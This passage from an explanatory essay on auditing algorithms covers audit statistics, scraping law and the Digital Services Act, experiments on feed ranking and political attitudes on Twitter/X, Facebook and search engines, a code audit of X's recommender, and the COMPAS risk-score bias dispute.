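The study established a disparity but not what caused it. Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that it assigned its ad texts by surname, not first name. Google's software then learned which text attracted the most clicks, so the pattern may have arisen because people clicked more often on "Arrested?" beside Black-identifying names. If the company's account was true, some of the gap could also have come from differences in surnames, which Sweeney did not hold constant. Searching for real people called Latanya and Jill who shared a surname would have helped to settle whether it did.

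### A sock-puppet audit, worked through

An auditor can sometimes prove an accusation with a single example, without statistics. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) explains that if a travel site promises to list flights by price, one expensive flight above a cheaper one breaks the promise. Failing to find such a pair proves less, because an auditor can try only a fraction of the possible searches. If 300 random searches turn up no violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

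Testing the suspicion about the jobs site requires comparing rates. The researcher creates 1,000 profiles with the same age, city and work history, and randomly labels 500 male and 500 female. Each profile visits the same pages, and she records whether the advertisement appears at least once. It appears for 60 of the male profiles (12 per cent) and 40 of the female profiles (8 per cent).

She then asks how large a gap chance would usually produce if gender made no difference. In that case the best estimate of the rate for everyone is 100 out of 1,000, or 10 per cent.

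standard error = √(0.10 × 0.90 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.019

z = (0.12 − 0.08) / 0.019 ≈ 2.1

The standard error is the typical size of a chance gap between two such groups, and z is the observed gap divided by the standard error. A z of 2.1 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.035, which means that if gender made no difference, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur in about 3.5 per cent of such audits. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that gender made no difference. The size of the effect also remains uncertain, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 7.7 percentage points.

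Now suppose she recorded 20 advertisements and this one had the largest gap. Even if the site ignored gender, the chance that at least one of 20 independent tests would give a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The Bonferroni correction, a simple remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This lowers the threshold to 0.0025, so a p-value of 0.035 is no longer significant. With the same 100 appearances, the split would have to be at least 65 to 35. She could also use the first run only to choose this advertisement, then test it alone on 1,000 new profiles with the ordinary threshold of 0.05.

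The calculation also assumes that the profiles are independent, which is hard to arrange. Sites sell advertising space by auction, and advertisers run out of money. If the male profiles browse in the morning and the advertiser spends its daily budget by noon, men will see more of the advertisement for a reason unrelated to gender. Sending all the inputs at the same time, as Diakopoulos advised, avoids this.

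Shared equipment causes a subtler error. Suppose she runs the profiles in single-sex batches of ten, each on its own server, and the site partly tailors its advertisements to the server's location. If results within a batch have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the gap grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. That lowers z to about 1.5 and raises p to about 0.13, so the gap is no longer significant. Mixing men and women on each server would avoid most of this increase in variance.

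Because of personalisation, a profile that happens to see a nursing job first may go on to see more nursing jobs, so 50 page views by one profile are not 50 independent observations. Researchers can compare two groups of identical male profiles to see how much results vary by chance. If these groups often differ by four percentage points, a four-point gap between men and women is weak evidence of different treatment. Even a sound result describes only new accounts with short, artificial histories, and real women may receive the advertisement more or less often than the female test profiles did.

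*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) describes a 2020 audit in which puppets imitating white users received more housing advertisements, while those imitating African Americans received more advertisements for predatory rent-to-own schemes.

### What auditors have examined

Bandy reviewed 62 audits and sorted them by the harm they mainly investigated. Twenty-one looked for discrimination, in which a system treats or affects people differently because of traits such as race, sex or location. Another 29 looked for distortion, in which a system misrepresents reality, for example by favouring one party's news in search results. Seven looked for misjudgement, meaning wrong predictions or classifications. Five looked for exploitation, such as inferring sensitive facts about people without their consent.

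These categories overlap. For example, Bandy's scheme counts audits of facial-analysis software as discrimination, although they measured misclassification. A second coder who tried the first version of the scheme on 12 studies agreed only moderately with Bandy, though agreement became perfect after a revision. The totals give a rough idea of researchers' interests, but they don't show how common each harm is.

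*WEIRD Audits* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) extended the review to 176 audits published by the end of 2024, all of systems that the public can use directly. ("WEIRD" is psychologists' shorthand for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.) The field grew from fewer than five studies a year before 2017 to more than 30 a year in 2023 and 2024, and most of the growth was in studies of distortion. The most common method was scraping without simulated users, with 87 studies, while 48 modelled particular kinds of user, 32 recruited people and only one audited code.

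The studies concentrated on a few places and companies. The United States featured in 100 of them and Germany, the next most common country, in 24. Three-quarters examined content in English. Five examined Mandarin, and none focused on Hindi, which has about 609 million speakers. Sixty-seven audits examined Google Search and 31 examined YouTube, compared with five for TikTok and one or two for Instagram. Of the 38 studies that considered gender, 32 treated it as binary.

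These gaps matter because the same software can behave differently in another language, where it has different material to choose from. Urman and colleagues searched for papers in English only, which could exaggerate the dominance of English, but they also looked for audits published in six other languages and found no empirical ones. Lack of access cannot explain the imbalance either, since these platforms are open to researchers almost anywhere.

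### The law and ethics of testing

Audit studies break ordinary rules of research ethics because researchers deceive people and take up their time without their consent. Researchers have generally accepted this when the subject is serious and no other method would work, but there are limits. In 2001 a Columbia University business professor sent New York restaurants invented complaints of food poisoning to study their customer service. The dean called it "an egregious error in judgment", and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

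Sandvig and colleagues argued that testing software does less harm than testing employers, because it uses a little of a company's computing capacity rather than an employer's time. This is persuasive for a search engine, but on a jobs site, fake vacancies could waste real applicants' time and fake applicants could push real ones down a ranking.

US law was nevertheless stricter about software. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization", and prosecutors could argue that anyone who broke a website's terms of service had no authorisation. One of Sandvig's co-authors received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal. In June 2016 Sandvig, three other researchers and a media organisation challenged the law in court.

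By the end, the case concerned a plan by two of them, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, to create fictitious job seekers and vacancies and test whether race or gender affected the rankings. Each profile or posting would state that it was not real. In March 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Sandvig v. Sessions* that merely breaking a consumer website's terms was not a crime under the Act. To commit a crime under it, a user would have to get past a real barrier, such as a password check, without permission. The judge reasoned that website terms are long, changeable and seldom read, and that enforcing them as criminal law would let every website owner define its own crimes. The court left open the possibility of civil liability and did not decide whether a researcher who continued after receiving a company's letter forbidding access would be breaking the law.

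The ruling was one judge's view, and no order stopped the government from prosecuting. The researchers appealed, according to *Sandvig v. Barr*, a summary by the ACLU of D.C., the civil-liberties group that represented them. They dropped the appeal after the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Farella Braun + Martel's *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say* explains that the federal appeals court for the western states reaffirmed in April 2022 that the Act does not cover automated collection of public data.

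The main danger for an American auditor is now a civil lawsuit. The law firm ZwillGen's *How Artificial Intelligence is Shaping Web Scraping Litigation* (2026) notes that the United States has no single law on scraping and that court rulings are often too narrow to yield consistent principles. Companies can still sue for breach of contract, and they can change their terms at any time. TikTok's terms allowed non-commercial scraping in 2021 but banned all automated collection by the end of 2022. Some prohibitions are mainly precautionary. Urman, Smirnov and Lasser report that one large platform told a researcher that collecting its data was fine, but its legal department then advised against confirming this in writing.

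Le Merrer and colleagues, writing mainly about French law, warn that European auditors may be prosecuted, whatever they find, if neither the law nor the platform permits the audit. A court may also reject evidence that relied on real people's data, such as résumés copied from the web. Auditors can avoid that problem by inventing data, but conclusions drawn from their own model of the system may be weak proof.

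Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act offers another route by obliging platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to give researchers access to data. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026, classing it as a search engine. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reporting on a conference talk that September, called the access "helpful, but not a perfect solution". One limit for auditors is that a company's existing data cannot replace an experiment in which the researcher chooses the inputs.

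The Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the Act's transparency rules. In July 2026 it approved X's plan to comply, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported. The fine is still in dispute, and the US government has joined the effort to overturn it, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

### Who can afford to audit

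A researcher who would win in court may still be unable to pay for the case. Urman, Smirnov and Lasser report that university lawyers typically advise against collecting platform data, while ethics boards say the matter is outside their remit. Many researchers go ahead without formal approval, and so without their university's explicit protection. If a company threatens them, tenured professors can usually count on the university's lawyers, but junior researchers often can't. Junior researchers could also lose their next contract over a dispute, and sometimes their right to live in the country.

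Sandvig suggested in a 2021 lecture that tenured academics should therefore take on the risky audits. Urman, Smirnov and Lasser replied that tenured academics are disproportionately white and male, so leaving audits to them would probably narrow the range of questions, though they have not measured this effect. The review of 176 audits found that authorship is geographically concentrated, and 96 of the papers had at least one author based in the United States. Where researchers are based explains only part of what they study. Researchers in Switzerland contributed to 15 audits, none of which focused on Switzerland.

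Access also determines which organisations escape testing. An outside auditor can open accounts on a video site but cannot send a bank 1,000 invented borrowers or an immigration service 1,000 invented travellers. Independent audits are therefore rare in lending, policing and immigration, where a wrong decision may do far more harm than a badly chosen video. Diakopoulos proposed a right to submit test data to government agencies, which would have closed part of this gap. There has since been a separate dispute over how much access auditors of language models need.

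### A warning from the older audits

In the 1940s and 1950s, before civil-rights statutes, American civic groups worked with researchers on the first audit studies, documenting discrimination in their own towns and using the results to press for change. Some groups met the businesses they had tested to discuss the findings. Vecchione and colleagues argue that social scientists gave up much of this community involvement as they pursued statistical rigour, since a study that mails fictitious résumés needs no local testers. They also fear that algorithm auditors will do the same without noticing.

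Vecchione and colleagues also warn that an audit covers only a "thin slice" of a process. Of more than 100 hiring audits in one review, just 13 followed applicants through to a job offer, and these found substantial further discrimination after the callback. Similarly, a jobs site could rank men and women fairly, and a recruiter could then interview only the men. The researchers conclude that résumé audits necessarily underestimate discrimination. That is a little too strong, because a later stage could in principle narrow a gap, but the hiring evidence supports them.

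They also object to experiments that change only a person's stated race or name. Many important algorithms do not take race as an input, so changing it would have no effect. Changing only a name treats race as a label separable from a person's school, neighbourhood and work history, although race shapes all of these. An auditor can instead compare outcomes for real groups, but then has to show that the people tested resemble those the system will be used on.

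Software auditors have some good replies. Many résumé studies send each employer only one application, so they can show that discrimination exists but not who discriminates. Critics call this "villainy without villains". An algorithm audit usually names a system and its owner, so a forum has someone to question. Even a small part of the problem may be worth fixing when one ranking procedure handles millions of applicants.

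Giving up experimental control also has drawbacks. In 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they had access to the same assets. Others reported similar experiences, and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation, which eventually cleared Apple of wrongdoing. The complaints had reached a forum with power, but they came from a self-selected group and were not enough to determine how women in general fared. Vecchione and colleagues suggest letting the public find suspicious cases and having researchers test them systematically. For a credit card, systematic testing would need the lender's cooperation or a regulator's order.

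## From 2015: measuring influence on what people see and believe

Latanya Sweeney searched for names and recorded which advertisements appeared beside them. To learn whether an employer who saw "Arrested?" beside an applicant's name then hired somebody else, she would have had to study employers as well as software.

Researchers who study influence measure three things. Exposure is what a system shows people. Amplification is how much more or less it shows them something than a baseline would, such as a feed that lists posts newest first. Effect is the resulting change in what people believe or do. A politician can have high exposure without amplification if her millions of followers would see her posts just as often in a newest-first feed. An obscure account can be amplified to ten times its usual audience without changing anyone's mind.

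### Amplification on Twitter

Until 2016 Twitter showed users posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. It then began ranking posts by predicted relevance and adding some from accounts users did not follow, but it kept a random 1 per cent of users on the chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used that group as a baseline. The team, which worked for Twitter, counted a user as reached once half of a post had stayed on the screen for half a second.

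amplification = (share of ranked group reached ÷ share of chronological group reached) − 1

Suppose 40,000 people have the ranked feed and 10,000 have the chronological one. A party's posts reach 6,000 people in the ranked group (15 per cent) and 1,000 in the chronological group (10 per cent). The ranked group's percentage is 1.5 times the chronological group's, so the amplification is 50 per cent. An amplification of zero would mean that ranking made no difference to the party's reach.

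The team applied this measure to the accounts of legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking amplified every major party, and in six of the countries it amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167 per cent for the Conservatives and 43 per cent for the Liberals, and was not statistically significant in Germany. Contrary to a common belief about ranking algorithms, far-left and far-right parties were generally amplified less than moderate ones.

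But when the researchers measured each legislator separately, they found no association between party and amplification. Both results can be true because legislators' audiences overlap. Suppose there are 100 users in each group and two parties with two legislators each. Every legislator reaches 10 users on the chronological feed and 20 on the ranked one, an individual amplification of 100 per cent. In one party, the two legislators reach the same users as each other on both feeds, so the party's reach also doubles, from 10 to 20. In the other, the legislators share an audience of 10 on the chronological feed but reach separate audiences on the ranked one, so the party's reach rises from 10 to 40, an amplification of 300 per cent. A regulator worried about unequal treatment of politicians would therefore draw different conclusions from the same data than one worried about the spread of a party's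 message.

The baseline was also imperfect because people on the chronological feed still saw whatever ranked-feed users chose to share. This probably made the two groups more alike and the measured amplification too small. The comparison could not explain why amplification differed between parties, since parties use Twitter in different ways and the software may have responded to those differences.

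Some researchers subtract instead of dividing. For individual accounts, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) defines amplification as the number of an author's posts in users' ranked feeds minus the number in their chronological feeds. The two methods can rank accounts differently. An account that goes from 1,000 appearances to 1,200 is amplified more than one that goes from 10 to 40 when measured by subtraction (200 against 30), but less when measured by ratio (a 20 per cent increase against 300 per cent).

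*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared real users' two Twitter feeds in February 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company. It found that right-leaning accounts still gained more visibility from ranking than left-leaning or neutral ones, and that Musk's own account gained disproportionately. Accounts that paid for Twitter's blue verification badge did no better than unverified ones.

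### Search rankings and voting intentions

In 2015 the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published experiments testing whether a search engine could change votes by reordering its results. They called this influence the search engine manipulation effect. Epstein (2023) reprinted the paper in *America's Digital Shield*, his testimony to a US Senate committee.

The first four experiments used American subjects and Australia's 2010 election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, about whom the subjects knew almost nothing. They read short biographies, said whom they would vote for, and then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine that gave everyone the same 30 real results in one of three orders. One group saw the pages favourable to Gillard first, another saw those favourable to Abbott first, and a control group saw a neutral order. The subjects then stated their preference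 again. The fifth experiment used undecided voters in India during the country's 2014 election.

| Experiment | Subjects | Rise in votes for the favoured candidate | Subjects who showed no awareness of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 in San Diego | 48% | 75% |
| 2 | 102 in San Diego | 63% | 85% |
| 3 | 102 in San Diego | 37% | 100% |
| 4 | 2,100 across the United States | 37% | 91% |
| 5 | 2,150 in India | 11% | 99.5% |

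From the second experiment on, the American rankings hid the bias by placing one result for the other candidate near the top.

The percentages are larger than the change in vote share because Epstein and Robertson divided the gain by the number of people who already backed the favoured candidate. In the fourth experiment that number rose from 701 to 961 out of 1,400, a gain of 19 percentage points. Comparing the groups after the search is more informative. Gillard was supported by 70 per cent of those whose results favoured her, 54 per cent of the control group and 33 per cent of those whose results favoured Abbott. That is a very large effect for people with no other information. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues later replicated the effect in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2018), with a rise of 39 per cent.

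The Indian result is much smaller, but it is the best guide to a real election because those subjects knew the candidates well. If about a third of them backed the favoured candidate at the start, an 11 per cent rise is less than four percentage points. Epstein and Robertson also gave a figure of 19.8 per cent for India after excluding the 2.6 per cent of subjects who moved away from the favoured candidate. That figure deserves little weight, because excluding those subjects will always make the effect look bigger.

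They also suggested that noticing the bias might strengthen its effect, and *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* repeats the finding. In the fourth experiment, the rise was 45 per cent among the 120 people who noticed the bias and 36 per cent among the rest. Because the first group was so small, its margin of error runs from 32 to 58 per cent, so the two groups may not have differed.

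The experiments measured how a biased ranking could change people's stated preferences within minutes. They did not examine whether any search engine favoured a candidate, or whether the change lasted until polling day. Epstein and Robertson's conclusion that a search company could swing many elections "with impunity" depends on both.

### Switching off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram

Meta let academics change real users' Facebook and Instagram feeds around the US election of November 2020. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved a sample of consenting users to a chronological feed for three months. They had expected this to reduce polarisation over political issues, according to Tech Policy Press's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

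People spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. Despite these large changes in exposure, the researchers detected no significant change in issue polarisation, political knowledge or affective polarisation, which is hostility towards supporters of the opposing party.

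*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a companion experiment on 23,377 American adults. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the researchers reduced how much users in the treatment group saw from people and pages that shared their politics. The change did not reduce polarisation either.

Critics later noticed that Meta had changed Facebook's feed algorithm during the companion experiment. According to a statement from University College Dublin (UCD), Meta made 63 emergency changes around the start of November, about five weeks into the experiment, to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. Users who kept the ordinary algorithm therefore saw less of this news than usual for part of the study. This weakens the finding that the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy material, since Facebook's usual algorithm might have shown more of it than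 the altered one did. It casts less doubt on the finding about attitudes, though that finding also reflects the altered algorithm.

### Experiments on X

In the summer of 2023, a group of economists ran an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). They paid American users to use only the algorithmic feed or only the chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. X already offered both feeds, so the researchers needed no access to its software. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

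This let the researchers measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose from 33 to 41 per cent. On an index of all the policy and news questions, opinion moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average). Switching the algorithm off produced a change of 0.02, which was not statistically significant. The second comparison had three times as many participants, so a small sample does not explain the lack of a significant effect.

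The posts people saw and the accounts they followed may explain these results. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while posts from news organisations appeared 58 per cent less often. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. Following these accounts also brought more conservative posts into their chronological feeds. When people who had long used the algorithmic feed switched to the chronological one, they still followed the accounts the algorithm had led them to.

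Gauthier and colleagues think this helps to explain Meta's results. By 2020 Facebook's users had lived with its algorithm for years, and three months without it may not have reversed its earlier effects. The explanation is plausible but unproven. People who choose a chronological feed are older and better educated than other users, and although the researchers adjusted for that, they could not adjust for personality. A preference for control, for example, might affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one.

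Neither switch changed affective polarisation or party loyalty, but two other experiments reduced affective polarisation by targeting particular content. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024, published in the journal Science in November 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for political violence, and the extension treated a post as harmful if it expressed at least four of them.

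After three days of observation, the extension ran for a week, pushing these posts down some people's feeds and adding more to others'. Participants rated the opposing party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer such posts raised the rating by 2.1 degrees, and seeing more lowered it by 2.5. The direction is convincing because the two groups moved opposite ways, but the size is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 for the 2.1-degree rise. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading, but the researchers found no such difference in a survey afterwards.

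In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a larger test lasting six months, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X either the ordinary ranking or one of five alternatives. One promoted posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, and another inserted news from credible outlets. Taken together, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. As part of that index, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one fell by about 1.5 degrees. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, while time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day.

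The effect was small. It was on one of ten outcomes the team had planned to test, and its p-value was reported only as below 0.05. Seven of the ten outcomes did not change, including empathy for the other side and knowledge of the news. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect a bigger effect if platforms adopted such rankings for everyone, because authors would then have a reason to write differently, but an experiment on scattered individuals cannot test this.

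### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences between the treatments. A chronological feed removes both the good and bad choices the algorithm makes. On Facebook it reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content, and such changes could offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they thought harmful, which made up about a tenth of the average feed.

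The outcomes also differ. Opinions about a current criminal case are probably easier to change in seven weeks than loyalty to a party. The platforms and years differ too. X in 2023 had an owner with strong political views, while Facebook in 2020 was trying to suppress false election news.

Another proposed explanation is the platforms' involvement. A company can refuse to take part, or change its software during a study. Joshua Tucker, who worked on the Facebook experiments, and Jenny Allen argued in *Science* that the need for cooperation is a major problem because companies rarely agree to it, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Studies that depend on cooperation could also miss long-term effects if a company allows only short experiments on people who have used its algorithm for years.

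Independent studies face the same problem. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X and also found no effect when they switched the algorithm off. They had to rely mostly on participants' word that they had stayed on the assigned feed. To measure long-term effects, researchers would want people who had never had the algorithm, and platforms are best placed to provide them. Twitter had such a group from 2016. If it had surveyed that group's political opinions in 2020, it might have learned how four years of ranking had affected other users, but Huszár and colleagues reported only on reach.

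### Reading X's code

None of this shows which part of X's software favoured conservative posts. X published much of its recommendation code in 2023 and a major update in September 2025. Musk had promised that outsiders would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what people would see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), researchers at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, tested whether outsiders could do so.

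The code has about 615,000 lines, so they used what they call a backwards walk instead of reading it from the beginning. They first listed the features that X had described as active or new. Then they started from the code that assembles the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the programs and data behind it, setting aside any code that the current timeline never runs. Each trace ended either inside the published code or at a dead end, where running code relied on something X had not released.

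They sorted the components into four tiers:

- Fully inspectable: the logic and its settings are both public, as with the rule that drops posts more than 48 hours old.
- Parameter-dependent: the logic is public, but X sets the values elsewhere.
- Interface only: the code calls an outside service, and an auditor can see what comes back but not how the service produced it.
- Opaque: the code contains only a name, as with a table of "evergreen" posts that get extra chances of appearing.

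The code X released shows the steps for scoring a post, but an outsider cannot use it to calculate the score. For example, X might show a reply by someone with a paid badge to a person who does not follow the author. If the reply is recent enough, a ranking model called Navi, which is not in the release, estimates 15 probabilities, such as the chance that the viewer will like the reply or answer it. The code multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds the results, but every weight in the published version is zero because X keeps the real ones in its private settings. The code then multiplies the total by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. This leaves 56 per cent of the score, unless X has changed those numbers too.

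Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends: two ranking models, the real values of the weights and of the on-off switches, the computations behind the similarity and reputation scores, three parts of the system built on Grok (X's language model), two sources of evergreen posts, the origin of three kinds of verification badge, and a video feature. They found another 36 references to missing settings in leftover 2023 code. If they had not checked which code runs, they would have reported on mechanisms that X no longer uses.

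X made the system harder to audit in 2025 by adding Grok. The code can attach 13 Grok annotations to each post, including whether it is spam, violent or "slop", and can remove posts based on some of them. X released neither the instructions given to Grok nor any definition of these labels, so an author whose post was removed as spam could not find out how X defined spam. Outsiders could at least see the design of the older safety classifiers. Even if X released Grok itself, auditors would also need the labels X had stored, because a language model may label the same post differently the next time.

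One label records whether a post leans left or right. According to a comment in the code, it does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this. But the code can log how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts each user received, and the release does not show what X does with those logs.

The paid badge shows why auditors need to study outputs as well as code. The code released in 2023 multiplied a paying author's score by four for followers and by two for everyone else, but *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* found no advantage for paying accounts in February 2023. X may have added the boost later, or something else in the system may have offset it. By 2025 the explicit boost was gone, but the badge was still an input to Navi, though its influence was unknown.

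The audit describes the code X published, which may differ from the code it runs. X also released a rewritten version in January 2026 that Bekavac and Mayer did not examine.

### The Digital Services Act

They present the points where their research could go no further as a list of what to request under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections, fundamental rights, public health and children. The law lists the design of recommendation systems as a possible source of these risks, so a platform has to consider its ranking as well as its users' posts.

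Article 37 requires these companies to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. Auditors need a way to test, for example, whether a ranking system endangers civic debate. Bekavac and Mayer cite a warning that without concrete methods, the audits could amount to "audit-washing". Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations in plain language.

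Article 38 also requires them to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. The X experiment suggests that this option may not undo an algorithm's influence on people who already follow the accounts it promoted, though it could still protect new users.

Article 40 gives researchers access to platforms' data and lets regulators demand an explanation of how a recommendation system works. For data that is not public, researchers need official approval and must be studying systemic risks. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X for three breaches, none of which concerned how it ranks posts: obstructing researchers' access to data, the misleading design of its paid badge, and faults in its public archive of advertisements. X is still contesting the fine.

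The Commission has also opened a formal investigation into the risks of Grok. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argued in July 2026 that posts boosted by a paid subscription should carry an advertising label, a question the fine did not settle. It is also legally uncertain whether researchers can get the missing weights and instructions, because Article 40 neither mentions nor excludes source code.

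## 2016: criminal risk scores and the dispute over how to measure bias

Northpointe, an American company that sold risk scores to courts and prisons, treated its formula as a trade secret. But Florida's open-records laws let reporters see the scores, and public records showed which defendants police later arrested again. In 2016 ProPublica could therefore compare thousands of predictions with their outcomes, which earlier investigators of black-box systems had mostly been unable to do.

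The product was COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its scores draw on answers to 137 questions, which defendants provide or officials fill in from criminal records. Northpointe told ProPublica that the formula considers education and employment, among other things, but would not share the calculations. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that the company now trades as Equivant and credits the investigation with spurring research into algorithmic fairness.

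### The Broward County records

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* draws on scores that the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, released for all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial, so the reporters kept only the 11,757 people scored at that stage. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked 400 random cases and found errors in 3.75 per cent.

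COMPAS is supposed to predict a new offence within two years, so ProPublica counted new arrests within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. After it dropped people with less than two years of records, 7,214 remained, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white.

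| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated white defendants as lower risk far more often than Black defendants.

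ProPublica also tested whether criminal history explained the difference. After controlling for age, sex, earlier offences, current charge and later arrests, it found that Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. This is weaker evidence than the error rates because the model covered only a few of the items in the COMPAS questionnaire, so it can't show whether race or another factor, such as unemployment, raised the scores.

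### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered that COMPAS had similar precision for both races. Precision, the share of flagged people who go on to have a new arrest, was 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white ones. Anthony Flores and two co-authors defended COMPAS on the related ground of calibration, which means that people with the same score have a new arrest at the same rate whatever their group. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) checked both claims against ProPublica's data and found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race and that its precision was similar for both races at ProPublica's cut-off and every higher one.

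The best argument for calibration is that without it, a judge could have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their race. A judge would have such a reason if they knew that a 7 meant a 60 per cent chance of a new arrest for a white defendant and 40 per cent for a Black one. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, accept this argument and call calibration crucial. In Broward, Black defendants had new arrests slightly more often than white defendants in the same risk category, so COMPAS did not overstate their chance of arrest relative to that of white defendants.

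Other objections to ProPublica were weaker. Some critics said it should not have counted medium scores as a flag, but counting only high scores makes the ratio between the false positive rates larger, at 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white ones.

ProPublica also found that COMPAS was poorly calibrated between men and women. Of the defendants rated high risk, 61 per cent of men had a new arrest within two years, against 48 per cent of women, so a judge who read the label the same way for both would overestimate the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward did not use it. The accuracy of COMPAS was also limited, even where it was equal across groups. It ranked the risk of two defendants correctly about 64 per cent of the time, and Northpointe itself generally described anything from 60 to 70 per cent as low to moderate.

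### Why both could be right

Take a group of N people. The number who will have a new arrest is N × base rate, and the software correctly flags N × base rate × (1 − false negative rate) of them. Precision determines how many wrong flags come with each correct one: (1 − precision) / precision. At 60 per cent precision, for example, that is two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the N × (1 − base rate) people who will have no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

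false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

Suppose the software has a precision of 60 per cent and a false negative rate of 40 per cent in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50 per cent, so 500 people will have a new arrest. The software flags 300 of them, and because its precision is 60 per cent, it flags 500 people in total. The other 200 are among the 500 people who will have no new arrest, so the false positive rate is 40 per cent.

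In the second group the base rate is 30 per cent. The software flags 300 people, including 180 of the 300 who will reoffend. The other 120 flags are wrong, a false positive rate of about 17 per cent among the 700 people who will not reoffend. Precision is the same in both groups, but a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

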